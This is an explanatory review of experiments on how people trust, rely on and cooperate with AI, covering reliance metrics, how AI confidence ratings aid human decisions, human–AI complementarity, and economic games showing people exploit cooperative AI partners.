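# How People Cooperate with AI: Experiments on Trust, Reliance and Metacognitive Cues

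## What these studies measure and the terms they use

Research on cooperation between people and artificial intelligence (AI) studies how people behave when an AI system takes part in their decision or task, including whether they treat it fairly, take its advice and notice its mistakes. Cognitive scientists, behavioural economists and specialists in human–computer interaction do most of this work, largely through online experiments with paid participants. They borrowed their methods from older fields. Economists had used games played for money to test whether strangers would cooperate, psychologists had studied how people use one another's advice, and engineers had studied why pilots and ships' crews rely too heavily on automatic controls or refuse to use them. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*,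 date the surge in studies of AI advice to around 2020.

The AI in these experiments has one of three roles. As a partner, it has interests that partly conflict with the participant's, just as someone else's self-driving car competes with a cyclist for room on the road. As an adviser, it suggests an answer to a question that the participant has to decide. As a producer of work, it writes a program or a summary, and the participant has to judge whether the work is sound. Findings about one role may not hold for another. For example, someone who willingly takes an AI's advice about tax may still cheat an AI in a game.

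### A game for money

Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) used two standard games in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*. In the Trust game, the players move in turn. Player one can either stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to player two, who chooses either 70 points each or 100 for player two and nothing for player one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same moment. Two cooperators get 70 points each and two defectors get 30 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 100 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 30 points more whatever the other does, but two defectors each get 40 points less than two cooperators. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate.

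Each participant in this study played one game once. At the start, they learned whether their co-player was another person or an AI, which the researchers described as being developed to be sensitive to outcomes much as people are. Participants who passed a comprehension test on the rules entered an online lobby, which matched them with their co-player. They then made their own choice, predicted the co-player's choice, and rated their confidence in that prediction from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The researchers paid participants real money for their points. They had the AI cooperate as often as human players had in the same position.

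The question about expectations separates two reasons for defecting. Players who defect because they expect the machine to defect are protecting themselves, while those who expect it to cooperate and defect anyway are taking advantage of it. Researchers use "machine penalty" for the overall drop in cooperation when people believe their partner is a machine rather than a human. Algorithm exploitation is the narrower tendency to take advantage of a cooperative AI more readily than a cooperative human. Player two's choice in the Trust game is the clearest test of this, because player one has already cooperated and so can't defect.

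### A question with advice

In an advice trial, the participant answers once before seeing the advice and once after. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) showed 110 people a three-second animation of falling dots in four colours and asked which colour was the most common. Participants picked a colour and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's pick and its confidence rating, and could revise both their answer and their rating before the correct colour was revealed. Each person did this 100 times. Other experiments use the same sequence with a different task. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) used multiple-choice questions about the logic of a short argument, with advice that was right on four of every six questions.

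Experimenters collect a first answer, before participants see the AI's advice, because a final answer that agrees with the AI does not show whether the advice had any influence. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that researchers need the person's unaided prediction to work out how well the best possible combination of human and AI would have done. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which collected a first answer. However, asking for a first answer probably changes the behaviour being measured. He and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues had successfully used it as one of several techniques to make people depend less on AI. Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot.

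When participants check work the AI has produced, they usually don't give a first answer of their own. They get a finished piece, which may contain a fault, and accept it, correct it or send it back. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, despite knowing enough to spot it.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. This form of the distinction comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which later work on AI still builds on. They described a chain in which beliefs about a machine produce trust, which leads to an intention and then an act. Other factors, including workload and self-confidence, can intervene at the last steps. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort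 than it saves.

People's trust in an AI tool, as measured by a questionnaire, may not predict whether they rely on it. Suppose two accountants have the same AI tool for classifying receipts. Ana rates her trust in it at six out of seven, but she doesn't rely on it because she knows her clients' books by heart and sorts the receipts herself. Ben rates his trust at two out of seven, but he has four hundred receipts due by the evening and accepts every label the tool gives.

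Definitions of trust vary between papers. The most widely used one, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one cannot fully monitor or control. Lee and See classed that willingness as an intention and reserved the word trust for the attitude behind it, an expectation that the other party will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the willingness itself as a psychological state. The difference matters little in the experiments, where trust is a person's willingness to be vulnerable and reliance is acting on an AI's output or leaving a task to it. Game studies are an exception. Karpus and colleagues follow economists in measuring trust by the decision to cooperate, so in their paper the word refers to behavior.

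Appropriate reliance means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting right output. Lee and See give examples of both from before chatbots. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

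### Counting right and wrong reliance

The usual measures are simple fractions, but the same person can look very different depending on which one is used. For example, a hypothetical participant might answer 100 true-or-false questions with advice from an AI that is right on 70 of them.

| | Final answer matches the advice | Final answer differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
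| Advice wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |

- Agreement with the AI: (56 + 12) / 100 = 68%.
- Overreliance rate: wrong advice accepted, 12 / 30 = 40%.
- Underreliance rate: right advice rejected, 14 / 70 = 20%.

Her final answers alone make her look rather gullible, since she accepted two-fifths of the bad advice. But if her first answers already matched the AI's on 60 questions, and she kept those answers, she must have switched on 8 of the 40 where she disagreed to reach 68 matches. Her switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which she moved to the AI's answer, would then be only 20%, and most of her agreement with the AI would be coincidence.

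Suppose the AI was right in 20 of the 40 disagreements and she was right in the other 20. She rejected right advice 14 times, so she switched to the AI's answer in 6 of the first 20, a score of 30% on what researchers call relative AI reliance. She rejected wrong advice in 18 of the other 20, a score of 90% on relative self-reliance. By these measures she is stubborn, even though she "accepted" 12 wrong answers. Ten of those were mistakes she had made before she saw any advice, and she switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice.

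Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, and published rates differ because authors choose different ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the word overreliance only when a person abandons a correct first answer for wrong advice, on the grounds that reliance can't be inferred when the first answer and the advice already match. The formulas in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divide by all initial disagreements, which would put this participant's overreliance at 2 / 40, or 5%, and her underreliance at 14 / 40, or 35%. Comparing an overreliance rate of 40% in one paper with 5% in another therefore requires checking the denominators first.

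She did gain from the advice. Her first answers and the AI's were each right 70 times, and her final answers were right 74 times. This is an example of complementarity, in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. But she missed most of the possible gain, because she would have scored 90 if she had taken the right side in every disagreement.

For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first guess towards the AI's figure, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 130 has a weight of 0.3. None of these measures suits a long conversation with a language model very well. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the output may be partly right, that the person may adopt one sentence and discard the next, and that the model may have begun to influence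 them several turns earlier by how it framed the problem.

### Confidence as information

To do better than 74, the participant needed a way to tell which pieces of advice to doubt. A sign that changes from answer to answer might help her do this, but an adviser's average accuracy will not, because it is the same for every question.

In psychology, metacognition means monitoring and regulating one's own thinking, including judging how likely one is to be right. *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kewenig et al., 2023) gives the example of a reader who checks how well they have understood a passage (monitoring) and decides to read it again (control). By extension, a metacognitive cue is any sign an AI gives of how sure it is: a percentage, a hedge such as "probably", an admission of error, or visible reasoning. The experiments do not depend on whether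 the AI has any inner sense of certainty.

Confidence can be good or bad in two independent ways. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Imagine two advisers that are each right on 70 questions in 100:

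- Adviser A attaches 70% confidence to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to reject.
- Adviser B attaches 99% to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 85% to the other 40, of which only 13 are right. Its average confidence is about 93%, far above its accuracy, but an 85 from B is a strong warning.

These studies commonly measure sensitivity with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly. Adviser A scores 0.5 and adviser B about 0.86.

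B's fault is also easier to repair. Relabelling its 99 as 95 and its 85 as 33 would make it both calibrated and informative, but A gives every answer the same rating, so relabelling cannot distinguish between its answers. More generally, Li and Steyvers say that developers can often correct calibration after training, while better sensitivity usually requires changes to the model or its training. Someone who knows the pattern in B's ratings could also apply a fixed rule, such as using the human's answer whenever B's confidence is 85. Combining human and AI judgements by a rule is called hybridisation.

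Without such a rule or relabelling, B is dangerous to newcomers, who will naturally read 85% as "very likely right". Lee, Pruitt and colleagues note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* (2025) that people often trust an AI's judgement more when its confidence rating is high, even on tasks where the AI is inaccurate.

The same measures apply to people. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), participants who had worked without AI help predicted their scores about 0.9 points too low on a six-point test, yet their confidence separated their right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.75.

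People have good reason to attend to confidence, because it helps them cooperate with each other. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs of people watch two very brief displays and say which one contained a faint odd patch. Each person chose alone, and if they disagreed they talked until they had a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member, even when nobody told them the correct answers. The advantage vanished when partners could share only their choices, even though they learned the correct answer after each trial. The results fitted a model in which partners share how sure they are and the surer one tends to prevail. In this model, the pair's sensitivity to the patch is (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the sensitivities of the two members. Equally sensitive partners should therefore gain about 41%, but if one partner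 has less than about 40% of the other's sensitivity, the pair should do worse than the better partner alone, as most such pairs did. The evidence that partners exchanged confidence is indirect, since it rests on this model fitting the results where three others failed. The researchers could not rule out that partners shared richer information and used it badly.

### Where alignment comes in

In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and standards that people intend for it. Nobody can write those standards out in full as a program, so developers rely on human judgement. Raters are people who judge AI output to help train or evaluate a system. They compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. People also supervise finished systems by reviewing their output. Both methods work only to the extent that people can tell good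 output from bad. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. A rater who rewards a wrong answer because it sounds confident is overrelying on it, much like a participant who accepts bad advice, except that the rater's mistake becomes training data and pushes the model towards sounding confident.

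## A model of when an adviser's confidence helps

Confidence ratings that mislead a hurried rater can help someone who knows how to read them. How much they help depends on how often the AI is right, how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and how often the person would be right alone. Li and Steyvers combined these three quantities in one formula using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that treats a judgement as the reading of a noisy signal. Their dot-colour experiment tested the formula's main predictions.

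### Building the formula

The model covers one multiple-choice question at a time. The person would answer correctly with probability c, and knows c. The AI answers correctly with probability θ and attaches a confidence rating to its answer. The person sees the rating and chooses between the AI's answer and their own.

Li and Steyvers describe the ratings with two bell curves, one for the AI's right answers and one for its wrong answers. A bell curve extends indefinitely in both directions, but a rating has to lie between 0 and 1, so they first convert each rating p to its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)). The logit is 0 for a rating of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. On this scale both curves have the same spread, σ, but the curve for right answers has the higher centre. The distance between the two centres, in units of σ, is d. If d is 0, the curves coincide and the rating gives no information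 about whether an answer is right.

The AUC follows directly from d:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random draws, one from each curve, and their difference varies more than a single draw does. A d of 1 gives an AUC of 0.76, and a d of 3.29 gives 0.99.

Bayes' rule turns a rating into a probability that the AI is right. This probability is θ halfway between the two centres, where the rating is equally likely under either curve. It rises with the rating, and rises faster when d is larger. An ideal user follows the AI whenever this probability exceeds c and otherwise keeps their own answer. The switch point is the rating at which the probability equals c. A more able person has a higher switch point, because the AI must be more likely to be right before its answer is a better choice than their own.

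The switch point divides each curve into a part below, where the person ignores the AI, and a part above, where the person follows it. Its distance from the centre of the right-answer curve, in units of σ, is

r = (logit c − logit θ)/d − d/2

So the person ignores a share Φ(r) of the AI's right answers, which is a loss. The wrong-answer curve sits d lower, so the person ignores a share Φ(r + d) of the AI's wrong answers, which is a gain. The accuracy of the person with the AI's help is then

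c[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)]

The bracket after c is the proportion of questions on which the person keeps their own answer, and c is the share of those they get right. The last term is the proportion of questions on which they follow the AI and the AI is right.

The formula contains d but not σ or the position of the curves. Calibration therefore makes no difference in this model if the user knows about any exaggeration in the ratings and corrects for it.

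### How a less accurate AI can help more

Take a person who is right on 55 questions in 100 and give them one of two AIs. One is right on 66 questions, with an AUC of 0.76. The other is right on only 55, with an AUC of 0.99. If the person makes ideal use of the ratings, the formula gives these averages:

| Per 100 questions | AI right on 66, AUC 0.76 | AI right on 55, AUC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows the AI, AI right | 54.9 | 52.3 |
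| Person follows the AI, AI wrong | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| Person keeps own answer | 28.6 | 45.5 |
| Own answers that are right | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Total right | 70.6 | 77.3 |

The less accurate AI makes 11 more mistakes, but it shows low confidence on nearly all of its mistakes. The person answers those questions instead and gets more than half of them right. With the more accurate AI, the person accepts 16 or 17 wrong answers because the AI seems confident enough, and rejects 11 right answers because it seems doubtful. Li and Steyvers use the term "inversion scenario" for a case like this, in which the less accurate AI leaves the person better off.

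Inversions have a limit because, even with perfect ratings, a person can do no better than take every right answer from the AI and answer the rest unaided, which gives an accuracy of θ + (1 − θ)c. For the AI that is right on 55 of 100 questions, this is about 80%. An AI with 85% accuracy would therefore be a better choice, even if its ratings were completely uninformative.

Inversions also require the person to know something, because a warning that an answer is probably wrong is useful only to someone with a better one. As c falls towards zero, the switch point falls with it, the person follows the AI on everything, and the formula reduces to θ, so the more accurate AI always gives the higher score. It starts to do so before c reaches zero. Someone guessing at random among four colours would score about 66 with the more accurate AI and 64 with the other.

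### The dot-colour test

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each of their 110 participants to one of five simulated assistants, with 21 to 23 people per assistant. Every animation contained 150 dots of the majority colour and 100 of each of the other three. Four assistants were right 66% of the time and differed only in the AUC of their ratings. The fifth was right 55% of the time, about as often as the participants, and had an AUC of 0.99. The final column below gives the formula's result with c = 0.55, the participants' average accuracy before advice. Standard deviations are in brackets.

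| AI accuracy | AI's AUC | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 (0.11) | 0.67 (0.06) | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 (0.12) | 0.69 (0.09) | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 (0.14) | 0.73 (0.07) | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 (0.13) | 0.78 (0.10) | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 (0.13) | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.77 |

With the four equally accurate assistants, people did better the more informative the confidence ratings were, and they were also more likely to beat both their own first answers and the AI. With the assistant whose ratings were uninformative, they did about as well as if they had copied its answer every time.

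The inversion also appeared, with people who had the 55% assistant outscoring those who had the 66% assistants with AUCs of 0.50, 0.76 and 0.89. The 55% group had started slightly ahead of two of those groups, but the differences held after adjusting for whether each first answer was right. Only the comparison with the 0.89 group was close.

The formula predicts the general pattern better than the exact figures. Participants with the three informative 66% assistants scored 2, 3 and 4 percentage points below its predictions, as one would expect if people read the ratings sensibly but not perfectly. Using each group's own starting accuracy instead of 0.55 changes each prediction by at most about a point. Each group's average has a standard error of one or two points, so no single gap is strong evidence that the formula is wrong. The formula also predicts that participants with the 66% assistant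 with an AUC of 0.99 would score five points higher than those with the 55% one, but the two groups tied, possibly just by chance.

The researchers set accuracy and sensitivity separately in the experiment, but the two tend to rise together in actual models. Across 102 variants of open language models on a reading-comprehension benchmark, Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC. For a set of image classifiers, it was 0.90. Exceptions included three Llama variants with low accuracy and high AUC. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlation may differ for newer ones. Still, someone choosing between two AIs often won't have to trade accuracy for informative ratings, because the more accurate AI will often give the more informative ratings too.

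### What the ideal user has to know

The ideal user in the model knows how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and how often they are right themselves. The participants knew neither at the start, but they saw the correct colour after each of their 100 trials, so they had a good chance to learn how well their assistant's confidence ratings predicted its accuracy. Someone who asks a chatbot for legal advice may never find out whether the advice was right.

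In a perspective article with no new data, Lee and colleagues argue that an AI's confidence ratings help only if the user also knows how far to trust them. They propose telling users directly about the AI's sensitivity, meaning how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. Because a bare statistic would mean little to most people, they suggest a thermometer-like scale running from no sensitivity to high sensitivity, or a demonstration of five to ten minutes in which the user watches one AI whose ratings track its accuracy and another whose ratings don't. They leave open whether the AI should report its own sensitivity or a separate program should monitor it, since a system with biased confidence might also misjudge its sensitivity. They also distinguish trusting an AI to the right degree from combining its advice with one's own judgement in the best way, and they expect that people could do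 the first and still fail at the second.

Li and Steyvers describe their model as an upper bound on what people can achieve, because real users fall short of the ideal. But the simple formula isn't a strict ceiling, because it assumes the person is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose someone who averages 55% is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and their confidence matches their accuracy on each half. They could keep their own answers on the first half, copy a 66% AI on the rest, and score 78%, even if the AI's confidence ratings were uninformative. Li and Steyvers also derive a longer formula for people whose confidence varies in this way, and it produces inversions too.

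Li and Steyvers tested the longer formula in a companion paper, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025). They took noisy photographs that both people and image classifiers had labelled, and formed 4,000 human–AI pairs. For each photograph, a computer chose the answer of whichever member of the pair was more accurate at its stated level of confidence. The resulting accuracies correlated at 0.92 with the formula's predictions, and the person's metacognitive sensitivity raised them about as much as the AI's did. This is good evidence for the formula, but it is little evidence of how well people can use confidence ratings, because a computer made the choices using each member's record.

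### When human and AI make the same mistakes

The formula also assumes independent errors, meaning that the person is as accurate on questions where the AI is unsure as on all the others. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 55 questions and has an AUC of 0.99. If the person knows the same 55 answers, the warnings are useless, because the person is also wrong whenever the AI is, and the pair scores 55. If the person instead knows all 45 answers that the AI gets wrong, and 10 of the others, the pair scores about 96. The predicted 77 lies between these extremes. In the dot experiment, every display had the same margin between colours, so no trials were especially hard for both the person and the AI. Real questions differ in difficulty, and some, such as reading a blurred X-ray, are hard for both.

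In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) measured the overlap. They collected the 1,200 photographs used in the companion paper, which show everyday things such as chairs, bears and bicycles, each at four levels of distortion. The 145 participants gave nearly 29,000 labels and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks labelled the same pictures. The researchers then combined labels and confidence statistically for pairs of people, pairs of networks and mixed pairs.

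They estimated how strongly the noise in the two members' scores was correlated in each pair. The correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 for two networks. For two equally able members with correlation ρ, their equations imply that pairing multiplies the strength of the signal by √(2/(1 + ρ)). With no correlation, the gain is 41%, the same as in Bahrami and colleagues' model of two equally sensitive people. The gain falls to about 20% at a correlation of 0.4 and only about 8% at 0.7.

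A mixed pair therefore has a modest advantage, which a difference in ability easily cancels. Steyvers and colleagues use a stricter test of complementarity than most researchers do, requiring a person and a network together to beat both two people and two networks. The mixed pairs passed only when the gap in accuracy between person and network fell within a fairly narrow range. A second person was sometimes a better partner than AlexNet, one of the five networks. Lower correlation would widen the range, but the researchers calculate that it would have limits even at zero correlation. When the two members differ greatly in ability, correlation can help, because a method of combining scores that accounts for the shared noise can use the weaker member's scores to cancel some of it.

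Both the person's confidence and the network's improved accuracy. On the most distorted pictures, mixed pairs reached 63.6% accuracy from their labels alone. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, adding the network's raised it to 70.7%, and adding both raised it to 72.2%. The network's scores had an advantage because they covered all 16 possible labels, while the person rated only the label they chose. Here too, a statistical model combined the judgments. The networks were also image classifiers, and a language model trained on human writing may share more of people's mistakes than these classifiers did.

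Calibrated advisers can still make the same mistakes. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered yes-or-no questions on which every party states a calibrated probability. They proved that any fixed rule for turning those probabilities into an answer will sometimes do worse than the least accurate party, unless the rule in effect always defers to the same party. The only exception is that the rule can safely follow any party that is completely certain.

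A confidence level can be accurate on average but badly wrong on the questions where the other party disagrees. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets 80 right. A person who is 60% sure of each answer disagrees with it on exactly the 20 it got wrong, and the person's own mistakes fall on questions outside these 100. Both are calibrated, but going with the more confident one gives the wrong answer in all 20 disagreements. Peng and colleagues find that successful methods of combining predictions rely either on independence or on a record of how the parties' predictions and the outcomes occur together. Independence is hard to guarantee between a person and an AI, so they recommend collecting that record.

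The model doesn't use the information in whether the person and the AI agree. In the dot task, suppose the person is right 55% of the time and the AI 66%, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong colours. When they choose the same colour, they are right about 88% of the time. When they choose differently, the AI is right 51% of the time and the person 32%. Under independence, knowing whether they agree doesn't change which of the two answers is better, but it should change how sure the person is afterwards. It can also justify choosing a colour neither of them chose, which the model doesn't allow. For example, if the AI picks red with almost no confidence, and its low ratings are reliable, a person who had also picked red should consider another colour.

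When a human and an AI answer a yes-or-no question, the choice between their answers matters only when they differ. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) turns this into an exact condition. A team that always keeps an answer its members share beats both members if and only if the human is right in most of the disagreements where the team sides with the human, and the AI is right in most of those where the team sides with the AI. Reliable confidence ratings are an obvious way to meet this condition, though it does not involve them.

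They checked the model against data from seven clinical studies, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final one. In three of the studies, the final diagnoses were more accurate than both the clinicians' first diagnoses and the AI's. In each of the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and when they overruled it, they were wrong more often than right. For example, 12 radiologists reading knee scans kept their own diagnosis over the AI's 440 times and were wrong in 238 of those cases.

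Some clinicians also abandoned a diagnosis that they and the AI had shared, a possibility that Li and Steyvers's model leaves out. In a study of colorectal endoscopy, 21 specialists did this 418 times, and the new diagnosis was right 245 times.

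## Economic games: how people treat a machine partner

The clinicians in those studies could gain only a correct diagnosis by overruling the AI, but a player in an economic game can earn more by not cooperating with a partner. Whether people cooperate with a machine therefore depends partly on what they think they owe it. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate but feel less obliged to cooperate in return. The best-known evidence comes from experiments on algorithm exploitation.

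### The original experiments

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game once, with either a human or an AI. The Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma had the payoffs described earlier. A point was worth two cents, so a player who returned a partner's cooperation earned 70 points instead of 100 and gave up 60 cents.

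Two more games had different payoffs for defecting. In Chicken, two defectors get nothing, while someone who cooperates with a defector gets 20, so defecting is the better choice only against a partner who cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 each and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, so a player who expects the partner to cooperate has no selfish reason to defect.

| Game and role | Cooperated with human | Cooperated with AI | Expected human to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
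|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, player one | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, player two | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human, yet they cooperated less with it in every role where they could profit from its cooperation. The gap was largest for player two in the Trust game, who already knew that the AI had cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, among players who expected their partner to cooperate, 71% cooperated with a human and only 54% with an AI, so slightly lower expectations of the AI might explain only part of the gap.

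At these rates, the AI did worse by cooperating. As player one, it averaged about 24 points when it passed the decision to a human, but it would have earned 30 by stopping. Human players who passed the decision to another human averaged about 53. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines learning from such encounters may become less cooperative themselves.

The statistical evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the other two. One-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, gave p-values of 0.028 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.025 for Chicken. Both would have been just above the usual threshold of 0.05 in two-sided tests. In the Trust game, a gap as large as the one observed would occur less than once in a million experiments if people treated both kinds of partner alike.

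The original experiments described the AI as sensitive to outcomes much as people are. Four follow-up experiments changed this description. Some participants read nothing about how the AI reasoned, and others read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than from a human, and both still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, cooperation with the AI rose. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to participants being more cautious and willing to cooperate in general, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

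Player one's cooperation in the Trust game may not be a favour, because 70 points is also the most that player one can get. The ninth experiment therefore used a new game. Player one could stop or pass the decision to player two, who could stop or pass it back. Passing it back could not earn player two more than stopping, and it risked leaving them with nothing. If player two passed it back, player one chose between two stars each and four stars for themselves, with each star worth 50 cents. When a human had taken that risk, 43% of players shared the stars equally, compared with 22% when an AI had taken it.

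### Japan and the United States

In their later study, Karpus and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and compared them with the 604 Americans who had played the same games for the 2021 paper. They translated the instructions and kept the payments similar.

The two countries differed most in how player two treated an AI that had cooperated. In Japan, 56% cooperated in return, compared with 34% in the United States. When the partner was human, 66% did so in Japan and 75% in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AIs at almost the same rate, 41% and 42%, while Americans cooperated with humans 49% of the time and with AIs 36%.

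After each game, participants rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner reported average guilt of 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese participants reported about the same guilt in both cases, averaging 2.5 for exploiting an AI. These ratings come only from people who chose to exploit their partner, and far fewer Americans exploited humans than AIs. Those who exploited humans may have been unusually untroubled by it, so the American ratings may understate how much worse most people would feel about exploiting a human than about exploiting an AI.

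The data cannot establish the claim in the paper's abstract that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. Japanese players in the second role cooperated 10 percentage points less with an AI than with a human. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they observed across the two games. The evidence better supports the conclusion that exploitation in the Trust game is weaker in Japan than in the United States. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries is too uncertain to support the same conclusion.

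The researchers also collected the data at different times, in early 2019 for the Americans and in the summer of 2021 for the Japanese. Timing alone probably doesn't explain the contrast, because Americans were still exploiting AIs in the Trust game in the follow-up experiments of 2020. The results also don't show which feature of life in Japan makes the difference. Karpus and colleagues used "culture" to mean only country of residence. They suggest that people in Japan may be more likely to believe that robots have feelings, may care more about their reputation even with a machine, or may be more likely to imagine a person who benefits from the machine's earnings.

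### Why people hold back

Low expectations cannot explain why people cooperated less with the AI in the Trust game, because player two chose after the AI had cooperated. A wish to beat the machine also fits poorly, because few players in the Stag Hunt gave up 50 points to finish 50 points ahead of a cooperative AI. Karpus and colleagues also doubt that people were treating the AI like a member of a rival group, since earlier research found that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation from them.

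Guilt is a more likely explanation. If people feel little guilt about taking advantage of a machine, they lose one of the ordinary reasons for treating a partner fairly. The pattern across the two countries fits this, and so do the results of the new game in the ninth experiment, where guilt differed more than any other emotion between those who exploited a human and those who exploited an AI. But these studies don't show that guilt causes the difference. Participants reported their feelings only after choosing and learning the result, and a player who has just taken money from a machine may play down any guilt.

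A simpler possibility is that exploiting the AI harmed no one. In the main experiments, no person received money for the AI's points. An American player who took 100 points instead of 70 gained 60 cents, which the researchers paid. On this view, the game with an AI was hardly a social dilemma, and it is surprising that as many as 34% of the players gave up the extra money.

People may also feel that a machine's cooperation doesn't deserve to be returned. When a human cooperates, their partner can assume that they weighed their own interest against the common one and gave something up. Karpus and colleagues suggest that people may not see a machine's choice as a sacrifice, because the machine was only following its programming or pursuing the goal it was given.

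### When a person receives the machine's earnings

von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, tested directly whether it matters who gets the money. They first went through the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not tell participants what happened to the machine's earnings. Only nine paid them to a person.

They then ran an experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions and the rest mostly received money. Some decision-makers played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. Others played a reciprocity game, in which the partner moves first and can either settle the outcome or leave the division to the participant. Leaving it to the participant could be kind or unkind, depending on the sums. Each decision-maker made 30 choices between a division that favoured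 them and one that favoured their partner, and the researchers paid out one choice at random.

The partner was either a human or a machine trained to imitate human choices. The researchers varied what they told participants about the machine's earnings, using the five approaches they had found in the earlier studies.

| Partner, and who gets the partner's earnings | Earlier studies using this approach | Generous choices |
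|---|---|---|
| Human partner | – | 29.9% |
| Machine; another participant gets the money | 7 | 24.3% |
| Machine; its programmer gets the money | 2 | 23.5% |
| Machine; no information | 132 | 14.5% |
| Machine; the machine keeps the money | 14 | 13.4% |
| Machine; nobody gets the money | 5 | 9.4% |

People were much more generous towards a machine when its earnings went to another participant. This closed roughly 70% of the gap in generosity between a human partner and a machine whose earnings went to nobody. A gap of five or six percentage points remained, which von Schenk and colleagues think is because having a machine as the intermediary makes the recipient seem more distant.

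The researchers also estimated how much people who were already ahead would pay to make their partner £1 richer. They would pay about 53 pence for a human partner, about 31 pence for a machine with a person behind it, and almost nothing for the other machines. Whether the person behind the machine was its programmer or an uninvolved participant made no detectable difference.

In the reciprocity game, people rewarded a machine's kind moves about as much as a human's if a person received the machine's earnings. They did not reward the machine's kind moves at all if nobody received the earnings, or if they weren't told whether anyone did. The machine followed the same kind of program in every case, so its kindness being programmed can't be the whole reason people withheld a reward.

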